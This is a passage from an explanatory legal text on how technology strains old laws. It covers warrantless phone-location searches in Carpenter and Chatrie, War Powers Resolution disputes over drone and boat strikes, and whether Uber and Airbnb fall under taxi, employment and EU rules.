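In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court took up the unsettled question of how far the third-party doctrine went. Police investigating a series of robberies of Radio Shack stores had obtained the phone records of a suspect, Timothy Carpenter, with a court order under the 1986 act but no warrant. Phone companies log the time and the tower whenever a mobile phone connects to a cell tower, and the log placed Carpenter near the robberies.

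The government argued that *Miller* and *Smith* applied, since the records belonged to the phone companies and Carpenter had given them the information. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a majority of five, disagreed. He reasoned that a record of everywhere a person goes reveals far more than a list of dialled numbers, and that people do not really share it voluntarily, because they can hardly live without a phone and a phone creates the record automatically. In the past, police who wanted to follow someone had to choose him first and then pay officers to do it, whereas cell-tower records let them trace anyone's past movements.

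Roberts called the decision narrow. It covered seven or more days of records and left open whether the police could get less without a warrant. It also did not overrule *Miller* or *Smith*. An appeals court still upheld Carpenter's conviction, finding that the agents had relied in good faith on the 1986 act.

### Chatrie and the circle around the bank

*Chatrie v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided on 29 June 2026, concerned geofence searches, in which police start with a place and try to find out who was there. In *Carpenter*, they already had a suspect and wanted to know where he had been.

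In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Cameras showed him apparently talking on a phone as he approached, and the police learned little else. They obtained a warrant directed at Google, whose Location History service logged the position of users' phones about every two minutes. The warrant drew a circle with a radius of 150 metres around the building, an area of about seven hectares that also took in a church, and set out three steps:

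1. Google would list the phones inside the circle during the hour around the robbery, without names. There were 19.
2. The police would narrow the list, and Google would provide two hours of movements for the remaining phones, inside and outside the circle. The police chose nine.
3. The police would narrow the list again and get the names. They chose three, and one was Okello Chatrie.

The police first asked for further data on all 19 phones and narrowed the list to nine only because Google insisted. Some of the nine had been to homes, a school or a hospital.

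Six justices held that this was a search. Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote for five of them, argued that everything that had mattered in *Carpenter* applied at least as strongly to Location History:

| | *Carpenter* | *Chatrie* |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Phone companies' logs of cell-tower connections | Google's Location History |
| Average location points per day | 101 | 720 |
| Precision | An area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles | About 20 metres |
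| Data on the defendant | 127 days from one company | Up to two hours |
| Police authorisation | Court order without probable cause | Three-step warrant |

Even the smallest area in *Carpenter* is about 250 times the size of a circle with a 20-metre radius. Location History could also estimate a phone's height, and so distinguish a doctor's office on the first floor from a flat on the tenth.

The database recorded 720 points a day, but the police got only two hours of Chatrie's data. At one point every two minutes, that is about 60 points, against more than 12,000 in *Carpenter*. The government's main argument was that two hours of movements reveal little about anyone's life. It also said that the Court had held in *United States v. Knotts* (1983) that officers who used a radio beeper to follow a car for hours had not conducted a search.

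Kagan replied that the Fourth Amendment does not require a minimum amount of intrusion before it applies. The recordings in *Katz* lasted 18 minutes. A short window limits the police less when they can pick it afterwards from a record of everything. Kagan worried that if the police could have six hours of data without a warrant, they could ask for 6 a.m. to noon and then for 12:30 to 6:30. The government had conceded that following someone into a home would "probably" be a search, but noted that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan thought this defeated the government's argument, since an officer cannot know what a search will find before making it.

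The government also relied on the third-party doctrine. Location History was optional, and only about a third of Google's account holders had switched it on. Kagan answered that Google repeatedly prompted people to do so and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise. Google did not tell them in the prompt how often it would record their position. Asked where the line was, the government's lawyer said that the case would be "much closer" if 80 percent of users had signed up. Kagan also wrote that nearly everything people do on a smartphone, including sending an email, requires them to opt in to something.

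In *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026), the surveillance-law scholar Orin Kerr agreed with the government that Chatrie had probably lost Fourth Amendment protection by turning on the location service. But he urged the justices not to rely on the short period the data covered, or on the absence of names at the early stages.

### The objections

Justice Samuel Alito, who wrote the main dissent, compared Google to a travel agency that gives a customer advice in return for being allowed to keep a detailed record of his road trips. He argued that for most of American history, the customer could not have objected if a grand jury had demanded that record. Alito also argued that the police never saw Chatrie's files, only a spreadsheet of facts that Google drew from them, and that nobody owns the fact that Chatrie was at a bank.

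The travel agency comparison is a familiarity argument and has the usual weakness of such arguments. An agency would have known about a few customers who had chosen to tell it about their trips. Google's database covered more than 500 million people, and the police could search it without knowing whom they were looking for.

Alito makes a stronger point when he asks where the new rule stops. Card payments are also nearly indispensable, and they show which doctors people see and which causes they support, yet *Miller* still lets the police get bank records without a warrant. He asked about Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments, and whether the rule would cover Apple Pay's location data. The majority opinion gives no test that would answer these questions.

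Justice Neil Gorsuch, the sixth vote for Chatrie, had similar complaints but a different solution. He saw no good explanation of why two hours of digital tracking invades privacy if an officer tailing the same man for two hours does not. He would have asked whether the records were Chatrie's property. Google's terms called them "your information" and let him edit or delete them, so Gorsuch thought they were among his "effects", as a paper diary would be. Someone who gives his car keys to a valet still owns the car. This approach has a firmer basis in the amendment's text, but protection would depend partly on terms of service, which companies write.

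The dissenters did not all agree. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only Alito's argument that the Court should not have decided the question. Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but thought it did not cover public movements that Chatrie had disclosed voluntarily.

### What the justices left open

The justices did not decide whether the warrant was valid. A warrant has to be specific about what officers may search, and this one let the police choose whom to look at more closely in steps two and three without going back to a judge. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held those two steps unconstitutional. Kerr considered the first step valid and the second unclear. The Supreme Court sent the question of the warrant's validity back to the appeals court in Richmond, along with the question of whether the evidence can be used even if the warrant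 was invalid, because the police acted in good faith. By October that court had scheduled argument, according to *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (Mealey's, 2026).

The ruling will not change much if judges approve such warrants easily. In *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail* (Macdonald, 2026), the computer scientist Jason Hong calls a warrant "a pretty low bar" because judges grant nearly all applications. Some courts have been stricter. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi ruled in 2024 that geofence warrants are unconstitutional. *3rd party doctrine* (Cushing, 2026) reports that federal judges in Mississippi have since twice rejected warrants for "tower dumps", which list every phone that connected to a given cell tower.

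The ruling also covers only phone location records that the government demands from companies. It does not settle whether an agency may buy the same data, which the section on the Pentagon and AI discusses. It also leaves open whether the government needs a warrant to use cameras that log passing cars, though Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, finds that recent federal and state cases point towards warrantless use being unconstitutional.

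The Supreme Court has taken years to rule on searches that use new technology. Among earlier cases, Brookings counted more than nine years from search to ruling in one about thermal imaging of a house, more than six in one about a GPS tracker on a car, almost five in one about searching an arrested man's phone and more than seven in *Carpenter*. *Chatrie* took seven, and by then geofence warrants had nearly fallen out of use. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices, and it told the justices that it could no longer answer such warrants.

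### Powers that technology took away

Investigators rightly say that technology does not always work in their favour. Google's change, which no court or legislature had asked for, removed a method that had solved crimes. Encryption has had larger effects. Even when a judge finds probable cause and approves a wiretap under all the conditions of the 1968 act, agents may receive only scrambled data, because only the sender's and recipient's phones can decode the messages. The FBI calls this "going dark".

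In 2016 the FBI had a warrant for the locked iPhone of a man who had taken part in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, but could not open it. A judge used the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their decisions, to order Apple to write software that would weaken the lock. Government lawyers presented this as an ordinary use of an old power. Apple replied that no court had ever made a company create a tool to defeat its own security. The FBI dropped the case after paying an outside firm to open the phone, so the court never ruled on Apple's objection.

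The 1978 law on intelligence wiretaps applied to calls on cables inside the United States but left out most international calls that travelled by satellite. Later, fibre-optic cables carried most international traffic, and foreigners' email often sat on American servers. Intelligence officials told Congress in 2007 that they now needed court orders to spy on foreigners abroad, whom the law had never been meant to protect. This law, too, relied on a proxy that had stopped working, but it had come to protect too many people. David Kris, a former Justice Department lawyer, argued that the officials exaggerated how much had changed since 1978. Congress nonetheless rewrote the law in 2007 and 2008 so that it depends mainly on where the target is and much less on how the message travels. The agencies can now also collect an American's side of a conversation with a foreign target without an individual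 warrant.

Companies can use such gaps too. When the police obtained a warrant in 2013 for emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin, Microsoft argued that warrants under the 1986 act did not cover data stored abroad, and an appeals court agreed. Congress overturned that result in 2018 by requiring providers to hand over data wherever they store it.

It is hard to say whether investigators have lost more than they gained. Peter Swire and Kenesa Ahmad argued in 2011 that it was a "golden age for surveillance", because location records, lists of contacts and new databases were worth more to investigators than the calls they could no longer hear. Encryption hides the text of a message, but usually not who sent it, when they sent it, or which cell tower the phone was using.

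## Armed drones and the limit on undeclared wars

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander-in-chief. In 1973 Congress passed the War Powers Resolution to stop presidents from fighting long wars without its approval. Lawyers for President Barack Obama in 2011 and President Donald Trump in 2025 argued that the resolution's time limit did not apply to air strikes that put few or no Americans in danger.

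### The 60-day clock

Congress passed the resolution over President Richard Nixon's veto as the Vietnam War was ending. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) sets out how it works. A president who acts without authorisation from Congress must report within 48 hours of introducing US forces into "hostilities", or into a situation where they are clearly imminent. Sixty days after the report, the president must withdraw the forces unless Congress has declared war or authorised the fighting, though "unavoidable military necessity" can justify up to 30 more days.

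The clock's main strength is that it works without a vote. The resolution also let Congress order forces home at any time by a vote of both houses that the president could not veto, but most lawyers think a 1983 Supreme Court ruling made that power unconstitutional. Congress now has to pass such an order as an ordinary law, and needs two-thirds of each house to overcome a veto. So if Congress does nothing, an operation has to end only if the clock applies to it.

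All this depends on the word "hostilities", which Congress deliberately left undefined in the resolution. At a hearing in 1973 a member of the House called the term "a very fuzzy area", and Senator Jacob Javits, one of the main sponsors, agreed and said the decision "would be for the President to make". The House committee's report on the bill was more definite. The bill's drafters had replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because they considered it "somewhat broader in scope", and they meant it to cover even a confrontation in which nobody had fired a shot, provided there was "a clear and present danger of armed conflict".

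Two years later Congress asked the executive branch how it understood the word. Monroe Leigh of the State Department and Martin Hoffmann of the Pentagon replied that it meant a situation in which US units were "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile forces". This was much narrower than the House report's definition, because it required both sides to be shooting. An exchange of fire was still a fair proxy for war in 1975, since forces that attacked an enemy could usually expect the enemy to shoot back.

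### Koh's four factors

In March 2011 the United States and its allies began bombing the forces of Libya's ruler, Muammar Qadhafi, who had threatened to hunt his opponents "house by house". The UN Security Council had authorised action to protect civilians. Obama reported to Congress within 48 hours, and on 4 April the US military handed the lead to NATO and moved into a supporting role. Congress had not authorised the operation by the 60th day, 20 May, and American strikes continued.

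Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended this before a Senate committee on 28 June. In his testimony, *Libya and War Powers* (Koh, 2011), he accepted that the president had to obey the resolution but argued that the operation was not "hostilities" of the kind that start the clock, because it was limited in four ways.

Koh began with the mission, in which US forces were mainly helping NATO allies protect civilians under a UN mandate. He called these circumstances very unusual and said that none of the earlier disputes over "hostilities" had involved them.

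The next factor was the exposure of US forces. No American had died, and Libyan forces were not exchanging fire with Americans. Koh's best argument from the text was that the 60-day clock starts when the president introduces forces "into hostilities", which suggests that Congress was thinking mainly of the danger to those forces. He also cited earlier presidents who had not applied the 60-day rule even though Americans were dying, as in Lebanon and Grenada in 1983 and Somalia in 1993. Those precedents help him less than they seem to, because nearly twenty Americans died in Grenada and more than two dozen in Somalia, and if the rule did not apply there, it is hard to say when it would. The Pentagon was giving "danger pay" to Americans who flew over Libya, but Koh answered that troops in Greece and Indonesia received it too.

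Koh's third factor was the risk of escalation, which he thought was low because there were no American ground troops. He contrasted Libya with the 1991 Gulf War, for which the United States had sent more than 400,000 troops.

Finally, he argued that the military means were limited. Most of the American contribution was refuelling and intelligence. American forces struck only Libyan air defences, apart from "limited strikes by Predator unmanned aerial vehicles against discrete targets". By comparison, NATO flew more than 14,000 strike sorties in 78 days in Kosovo in 1999.

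Koh said he might have reached a different conclusion if any of the four factors had been missing. He traced the approach to Leigh and Hoffmann, who had suggested in 1975 that "hostilities" need not include limited missions or sporadic attacks that posed little overall threat to US forces.

This was a respectable reading of a word that Congress had refused to define, and several leaders of Congress agreed with it at the time. Senator John Kerry, who chaired the committee, said that "No American is being shot at." But Koh dealt too quickly with the House report. He quoted its remark that "hostilities" was broader than "armed conflict" and then said that it gave no clear direction on what either term meant. The report's next sentence does give some direction, because it counts confrontations in which nobody has fired as hostilities. Kerry's committee eventually approved a bill stating that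 the Libya operation constituted hostilities, and the bill expressly listed "precision strikes by unmanned aerial vehicles".

### The lawyers who disagreed

Other senior government lawyers disagreed with Koh. Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who had run the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel under President George W. Bush, discussed a New York Times account of the dispute in *President Obama Rejected DOJ and DOD Advice, and Sided with Harold Koh* (Goldsmith, 2011). Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's general counsel, and Caroline Krass, the acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel, had told Obama that the operation did amount to hostilities and that he had to end it or scale it back. The executive branch generally treats the opinions of Krass's office as binding, but a president can overrule them, as Obama did here.

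Lawfare's *Liveblogging Session 7* summarises a later talk by Charlie Savage, the reporter who broke the story. According to Savage, Johnson and the head of the office thought that the United States would be out of hostilities if it stopped firing missiles. The refuelling and intelligence flights could then have continued. Their test is easier to apply than Koh's, because anyone with access to the facts can tell whether US forces are firing. It also makes the pilot's location irrelevant, since a Predator fires real missiles.

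### How much the Libya argument owed to drones

Drones were a small part of the Libya episode, though people often remember it as a claim that drone strikes do not count as war. *U.S. Forces in Libya Use Piloted Planes, Receive "Imminent Danger Pay"* (Goldsmith, 2011) repeats figures that military officials gave Savage. Since the handover to NATO, American warplanes had struck Libyan air defences about 60 times, and drones had fired missiles about 30 times. Outside the Beltway's *U.S. Planes Have Flown 3,475 Sorties Since Libya Mission Was Handed Over* quotes a broader count from the US military's Africa Command of 801 strike sorties, 132 of which had dropped weapons.

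Crewed aircraft carried out about two-thirds of the American strikes. Koh mentioned Predators once, as evidence that the force was modest. His exposure factor would have been the same if the United States had used only crewed aircraft, because no American had died in them either.

His reasoning nevertheless suited drones very well. If danger to US forces helps to decide whether an operation counts as "hostilities", the lack of a crew almost automatically weighs against that label. Piloted planes were safe over Libya because Qadhafi's air defences were weak, but a drone's operator would be safe even against a much stronger country.

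Senator Richard Lugar, the senior Republican on the committee, pressed Koh on this in writing. Some people had suggested that if the administration admitted that drone strikes were hostilities, the clock would limit its strikes on al Qaeda, such as those in Somalia. In *Questions for the Record Submitted to Legal Adviser Harold Hongju Koh* (2011), Koh replied that the law Congress passed after the September 11 attacks already authorised the use of force against al Qaeda, including by drone. The government therefore did not need a special reading of "hostilities" for those strikes.

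Lugar also asked whether US forces were in an "armed conflict" in Libya, given that the House had considered "hostilities" the broader term. Koh said they were, for the purposes of international law. He called this "a distinct inquiry" from the question under the resolution, which depended on the facts of the operation, particularly the dangers US forces faced.

### The boat strikes

Trump's military campaign against suspected drug boats began on 2 September 2025 with a strike in the Caribbean, and later spread to the eastern Pacific. On 4 September Trump sent Congress a notice "consistent with the War Powers Resolution", so the resolution's 60-day period ended on 3 November.

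An unnamed senior official then made the argument described in the first section, that strikes by distant drones are not hostilities. In the same statement, quoted in a Washington Post story that the Daily Herald ran as *Trump administration tells Congress war law doesn’t apply to cartel strikes*, the official also claimed that even at its broadest, the resolution "has been understood to apply to placing U.S. service-members in harm's way".

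This sounds like Koh, but it keeps only one of his four factors. The other three fit the boat strikes badly:

| Koh's factor | Libya after the NATO handover | Boat strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Support for a NATO operation with a UN mandate | An American campaign without a UN mandate |
| Exposure of US forces | No casualties and no exchanges of fire | None, according to the administration |
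| Risk of escalation | No American ground troops | Eight warships in the region by the deadline and more on the way; US forces later attacked Venezuela and captured its president |
| Military means | Mostly refuelling and intelligence | Repeated lethal strikes |

The claim about history is also doubtful. Brian Finucane, who was the State Department's lawyer for the War Powers Resolution under Obama and in Trump's first term, told the Post that the government had treated earlier long-distance strikes as hostilities, including those on the Houthis in Yemen in 2016 and on Syrian military facilities in 2017 and 2018. Just Security adds that the administration had reported the first boat strike. Since the boats were not in another country's territory, the only ground for a report was that the strike involved hostilities. This argument is persuasive but not conclusive, because presidents word these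 notices to avoid conceding anything. In his notice, Trump said only that he wanted "to keep the Congress fully informed".

Drones matter more to this version of the argument than to Koh's. Even so, the official said that drones "largely" conducted the strikes, so other weapons presumably conducted the rest. Distance and the weakness of the people in the boats kept Americans safe. Using a cruise missile or a high-flying bomber would have been about as safe. Finucane described the position as covering "drones or any standoff weapon against someone who cannot shoot back".

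The official assumed that the resolution's purpose is to protect American troops. Koh had described it a little more broadly, to include avoiding the risk of getting stuck in a foreign war. Unlike Hart's rule about vehicles in the park, the resolution states its purpose, which is to ensure that the "collective judgment" of Congress and the president applies when forces go into hostilities. That favours the critics, since Congress may well want a say in a long campaign of killing whether or not anyone can shoot back. But the resolution doesn't define "hostilities", so a government lawyer can still answer that there were none and Congress had nothing to judge.

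The official's reading had a large practical effect, since at least two-thirds of the deaths came after the 60 days had run out. The Intercept (2025) counted 20 attacks and at least 80 deaths by mid-November 2025, less than two weeks after the deadline. *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026), dated 30 September 2026 and published by the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group that opposes the strikes, put the dead at 234. A strike on 30 November killed six people and was the 73rd that the military had disclosed, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). The Associated Press then counted at least 246 dead and the news agency UPI at least 249. Inquisitr's *US military strike kills 2 aboard alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026) reported that a strike on 5 December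 killed two more, bringing the Associated Press count to 248.

### The secret memo

The administration's main legal justification is a classified memo from the Office of Legal Counsel. The memo is dated 5 September 2025, three days after the first strike, according to *Opinion & Order* (Engelmayer, 2026), a ruling in a lawsuit over the memo. Trump had authorised force against "foreign criminal groups" in July. In August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the strikes, reportedly without requiring the military to identify anyone on board.

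Journalists have reported part of the memo's contents. According to The Intercept, the memo declares the strikes lawful and the personnel involved immune from prosecution, and it includes a list of Latin American groups the government has designated as terrorist organisations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification* reports that the memo's main argument is that the conflict with these groups falls below the level of a "war" that Congress must approve. The magazine also reports that the senior lawyer at Southern Command, which runs the campaign, raised concerns before the first strike, and that others in the government overruled him.

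It is unclear from these reports whether the memo discusses the 60-day clock. The public learned of that argument from an anonymous official's email and accounts of a private briefing, whereas Koh had defended his in an open hearing and then answered written questions. Lawmakers could read the memo in November 2025. One senator said it was "broad enough to authorize just about anything", according to the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*.

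The ACLU and the Center for Constitutional Rights, another advocacy group, requested the memo under the Freedom of Information Act in October 2025 and sued in December. On 30 September 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected two of the government's grounds for secrecy. He found that the Pentagon had adopted the memo as its "working law" for the strikes, and an agency may not keep secret the law it is applying. But he held that the privilege covering advice to a president might still protect the memo, unless officials had shared it beyond the president's close advisers.

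To find out, he ordered the government to tell him privately who had seen it and why. The government objected that circulating the memo inside the executive branch could never end the privilege, and that the order violated the separation of powers. Engelmayer called both arguments "baseless" on 27 October. In mid-November the two sides were still arguing and the memo was still secret.

The administration chose to keep this reasoning secret. The same office wrote a memo justifying the attack on Venezuela, which Just Security observes the administration published almost immediately. A novel reading of a law is much harder to challenge when nobody outside the government can read the reasoning.

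### Armed conflict without hostilities

The administration says the United States is in an "armed conflict" with the drug cartels. It needs this claim because the military may not normally kill suspected criminals, but in an armed conflict soldiers may lawfully kill enemy fighters without trying to arrest them first. The Coast Guard used to approach and warn suspected drug boats.

The government's position is that the strikes are an armed conflict, so the killing is lawful; that they are not a "war" in the constitutional sense, so the president could start them alone; and that they are not "hostilities", so he can continue them indefinitely.

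On the House committee's understanding, "hostilities" is broader than "armed conflict", so every armed conflict involves hostilities and the clock must run. The government would presumably reply, as Koh did, that the question under international law differs from the one under the War Powers Resolution. He was right in principle, because words often mean different things in different laws, and a committee report is not part of the statute. Just Security concedes that Congress would be in a much stronger position if it had put the definition in the text. But it also makes the good point that Congress passed the resolution over a president's veto, so it would be odd to give more weight to the later views of the branch that had tried to stop it.

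Koh's distinction fits the boat strikes less well than it fit Libya. Nobody disputed that there was an armed conflict in Libya, where the government was using its army. The people in the boats are not known to have attacked US forces. Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force major general and military lawyer, defended the comparison by arguing that traffickers intend harm because they want to create addicts. Yet the administration argues that the War Powers clock does not apply because the boats' crews cannot hurt anyone in the US military. The stronger that argument is, the less the strikes look like a conflict between two armed sides.

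The two claims also resemble the arguments over drones in the national parks, which combined novelty with familiarity. The government treats the campaign as familiar warfare when it claims permission to kill, but treats remote strikes as outside the 1973 law when the time limit is at issue.

### Stretching "hostilities" without drones

Drones are not to blame for the weakness of the clock. Goldsmith returned to the subject after the government made a new argument about Iran in May 2026. In Executive Functions' *Trump’s Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy*, he traces how presidents have for decades read "hostilities" to suit themselves.

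In 1983 President Ronald Reagan had more than 1,000 marines in Lebanon. His administration appeared to deny that they were in hostilities even after hostile fire had killed some of them. Congress passed a law declaring that the clock had started, but the law also authorised the mission for another 18 months. Reagan signed it but questioned whether the clock had started.

Reagan's administration used a different method in 1987 and 1988, when the US Navy was protecting Kuwaiti oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and repeatedly fought Iranian forces. It sent Congress a separate report for individual clashes and often described the incident as closed. Each clash therefore had its own 60-day limit, which was never reached even though the conflict lasted at least ten months. Before the International Court of Justice, however, the United States treated the attacks as connected, asking the judges to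 weigh its response against a "recurring pattern of attacks" by Iran and not just the latest one. Obama sent a similar series of reports in 2014 about strikes on the Islamic State, as did President Joe Biden in 2023 and 2024 about strikes on militias backed by Iran.

Trump's argument about the 60-day limit in the 2026 war with Iran did not depend on new technology either. The war began on 28 February, and Trump ordered a ceasefire on 7 April. By then thousands of people had died in Iran, and the war killed 13 American service members. On 1 May, when the 60 days ran out, Trump wrote to Congress that there had been "no exchange of fire" since the ceasefire and that the hostilities had "terminated".

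Goldsmith thinks a real ceasefire could stop the clock, and that the precedents give this argument some support. He rejects the argument here because the resolution also covers imminent hostilities. The United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports on 13 April, and six days later a US destroyer fired into the engine room of an Iranian ship so that marines could seize it. Just Security reports that on 5 May the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said Iran had attacked US forces more than ten times since the ceasefire. So the argument probably failed even on the narrow 1975 definition.

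The Iran letter and the defence of the boat strikes rely on different tests. The administration said the US strikes in the Caribbean did not count as hostilities because no American was in danger. In the Gulf, where Americans were plainly in danger, it said there were no hostilities because nobody was firing. Together, the two positions would start the clock only when both sides are shooting at each other, which is roughly what Leigh and Hoffmann wrote in 1975.

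That definition now has a gap that was much smaller in 1975. Reagan's methods still required a president to present each clash as over, or to deny what was happening to marines on the ground, and such claims become harder to sustain as a conflict goes on. An attacker who is always out of range never has an exchange of fire. On the official's reading, a campaign of remote strikes could continue for years and kill any number of people without ever starting the clock. Unlike the human pilots over Libya, drones also make this possible against opponents who can shoot down aircraft. (The drones in these cases have human operators; weapons that choose their own targets belong to the section on the Pentagon and AI.)

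Drones may also weaken enforcement of the resolution, which is left to Congress because, as Goldsmith notes, courts have never enforced it. He still thinks the law has some influence, since it forces votes and gives critics something to cite, and Trump evidently felt he had to send the Iran letter. But the clearest success Goldsmith mentions, the Lebanon law, came after marines had died. Remote strikes on small boats produce no American casualties, so members of Congress face less pressure to stop them. Melissa Bert, a retired Coast Guard rear admiral, argues in *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* (2026) that a united Congress could still end the strikes through the annual defence bill.

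## Ride-hailing and home-rental apps

In the disputes over wiretaps, phone data and boat strikes, the US government argued that limits on its power did not apply. Uber, whose app lets people order a car ride, and Airbnb, whose website lets them rent a stranger's home for a few nights, argued that they were not in the businesses that existing rules covered. A private company can usually go ahead if no rule applies to what it does. Uber lost the argument in several courts. In California, it then joined other app companies in paying for a campaign to change the law.

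### What the rules protected

Most large and medium-sized American cities regulate taxis, often requiring a special licence and setting fares by a fixed formula, according to *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016), a study of companies that set out to change the law. The business scholar Ben Edelman explains in *When Your Competitors Ignore the Law* that in most places a driver for hire also needed a commercial driving licence, a criminal record check, and commercial plates, which often meant stricter inspections of the car. These rules benefit passengers, who can't check a stranger's brakes or criminal record before getting in, as well as other people on the road. Edelman argues in *Assessing Uber* that ride-hailing companies cut corners on insurance, inspections and background checks, and so pushed costs onto the general public.

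Some taxi rules are harder to defend as safeguards. Many cities capped the number of licences, and New York's cap was so strict that licences became extremely expensive. A cap may reduce traffic, but it also protects existing licence holders from competition.

Employment law protects people who depend on a company for their income and have little say over their pay. California gives employees a minimum wage, compensation for injuries at work, unemployment insurance and paid sick leave. Independent contractors, who are supposed to run their own businesses, generally get none of these.

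Taxi companies had usually owned cars, and employers had usually set working hours, so these were reasonable signs of who ran a transport service and who employed people. Uber did not own its drivers' cars or set their hours.

### "A technology company"

In *O'Connor et al v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al* (2015), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, drivers claimed rights that California law gives to employees, including the right to keep their tips. Uber replied that it was a "technology company", not a "transportation company". It said it supplied software for finding customers, owned no vehicles and employed no drivers.

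Uber had not always described itself this way. It began as UberCab and dropped the "Cab" after San Francisco ordered it to stop operating and objected, among other things, that the name presented it as a cab company. It had trademarked the slogan "Everyone's Private Driver", and its chief executive had written that it was "rolling out a transportation system in a city near you".

Judge Edward Chen focused more on what Uber did. It required new drivers to pass a background check, a city knowledge test and an interview. It also set the fares, monitored the drivers and dropped those who didn't meet its standards. He ruled that because the drivers performed services for Uber, they were presumed to be employees unless Uber proved otherwise.

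Uber had a reasonable case that its drivers were independent contractors. They chose their own hours and supplied their own cars, and one of the plaintiffs also drove for two competitors. California's test at the time depended mainly on the company's right to control the work, but it also listed thirteen other factors, some of which favored Uber and others the drivers. Judge Chen left the question to a jury. A great deal of money depended on the answer, since about 160,000 people had driven for Uber in California by September 2015, according to the company's statement *A Few Facts About the O'Connor Court Case* (Horrigan, 2015).

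### Uber and Airbnb under one EU law

In the European Union, being a technology company could bring a legal advantage. Under a 2000 directive on electronic commerce, a member state may not normally restrict an "information society service" offered from another member state. The term covers services normally sold at a distance, by electronic means and at a customer's request. A state may make an exception to protect consumers or public health, for example, but the measure must be proportionate. The state must also first notify the European Commission and ask the company's home country to act. Transport services fall outside the directive.

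The European Court of Justice, the EU's top court, first applied this law to ride-hailing in *Asociación Profesional Élite Taxi v Uber Systems Spain SL* (2017). Barcelona required a licence for every taxi. Uber ran its service from the Netherlands and connected passengers with non-professional drivers who used their own cars. Neither the company nor the drivers had licences. A taxi drivers' association sued Uber in 2014 for unfair competition, and the Spanish court asked the European court whether Uber provided a transport service or an online one.

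The judges accepted part of the technology argument, agreeing that connecting a driver with a passenger is in principle a separate service from the ride itself, and that an app that only connects them would normally qualify as an information society service. But they found that Uber did more. It selected the drivers, and without the app those drivers would not have offered rides and passengers would not have used them. Uber also had "decisive influence" over the conditions of the ride. It set at least the maximum fare, collected the money before paying the driver a share, and could exclude drivers over their conduct or the quality of their cars. The judges concluded that the app was part of a larger service that consisted mainly of transport. The EU had no common rules for such services, so each member state could regulate them.

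Airbnb's case came from France, where a tourism association complained that the company was acting as an estate agent without the professional licence that French law required. A press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *France cannot require Airbnb to hold an estate agent’s professional licence* (2019), summarises the ruling. The judges applied the test from the Uber case and held that Airbnb provided an information society service:

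| | Uber in Barcelona | Airbnb in France |
|---|---|---|
| **Did the app create the supply?** | Yes. The drivers would not have offered rides without it | No. Hosts and guests had other ways to find each other, some of them long-standing |
| **Did the company set the price?** | It set at least the maximum fare | It offered a tool for estimating rent but did not set or cap it |
| **Did the company control the service?** | It selected drivers and could exclude them | It had no decisive influence over the choice of hosts or homes |
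| **Legal result** | Transport service, open to national licensing rules | Online service, protected by the directive |

Airbnb also provided insurance and handled payments, but the judges regarded these as extras that did not change the nature of its main service.

The question about supply is the hardest of the three. Some Airbnb hosts would probably never have let a room to tourists without the site, just as Uber's drivers would not have carried passengers without the app. The judges reached a different answer for Airbnb because they considered whether people had other ways to rent out and find accommodation in general. Price and control are easier to check, but a company can change them. If Uber had let drivers set their own fares, its case would have looked more like Airbnb's.

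Airbnb also won partly on procedure. France had never notified the Commission of its estate agent law, and the judges held that it had to, even though the law was older than the directive. A government that followed the procedure could still have tried to justify a restriction. The association that had brought the complaint told Travel Weekly that France had since introduced new rules that applied to Airbnb. The company would face regulation in France, its spokesman said, "just not as a real estate agent".

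The two rulings at least show that using an app does not settle what kind of business a company runs. A more general test based on them appears in the section on when the argument is valid.

### The British drivers

Uber made a similar argument about employment in Britain, where it already had a licence to operate private hire cars in London. In the UK Supreme Court's *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others* (2021), two drivers claimed to be "workers", which would entitle them to the minimum wage and paid leave. This legal category includes some self-employed people. Uber had around 40,000 drivers in the country when the case first reached a tribunal in 2016.

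Uber said that its Dutch parent company only provided technology and that its London subsidiary was a booking agent for the drivers. In its view, the passenger's contract was with the driver, and the 20 percent of the fare that Uber deducted was a fee for its services. Uber combined the argument that it was new with a comparison to familiar websites that act as booking agents for hotels.

The drivers won at all four levels (UK Labour Law Blog, 2021). The Supreme Court unanimously held that judges should not start from the written contracts. It reasoned that the law exists to protect people in a weak position, and that employers, who usually write the contracts, could otherwise use them to remove that protection.

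The judges relied on how the work was organised:

- Uber set the fares, and drivers could not charge more.
- Uber imposed the contract terms.
- Drivers who declined or cancelled too many trips had to stay off the app for ten minutes.
- Uber warned drivers whose passenger ratings were too low, and eventually dropped them if they did not improve.
- Uber kept contact between drivers and passengers to a minimum, so drivers could not build up their own customers.

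A driver could earn more only by working longer hours. Drivers could choose when to log in, but once logged in they had little of the freedom of people who run their own business. The court also held that working time included time spent logged in, in their licensed area and ready to accept trips. If it had counted only the time with a passenger in the car, drivers would have been paid nothing for much of their day.

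### Proposition 22

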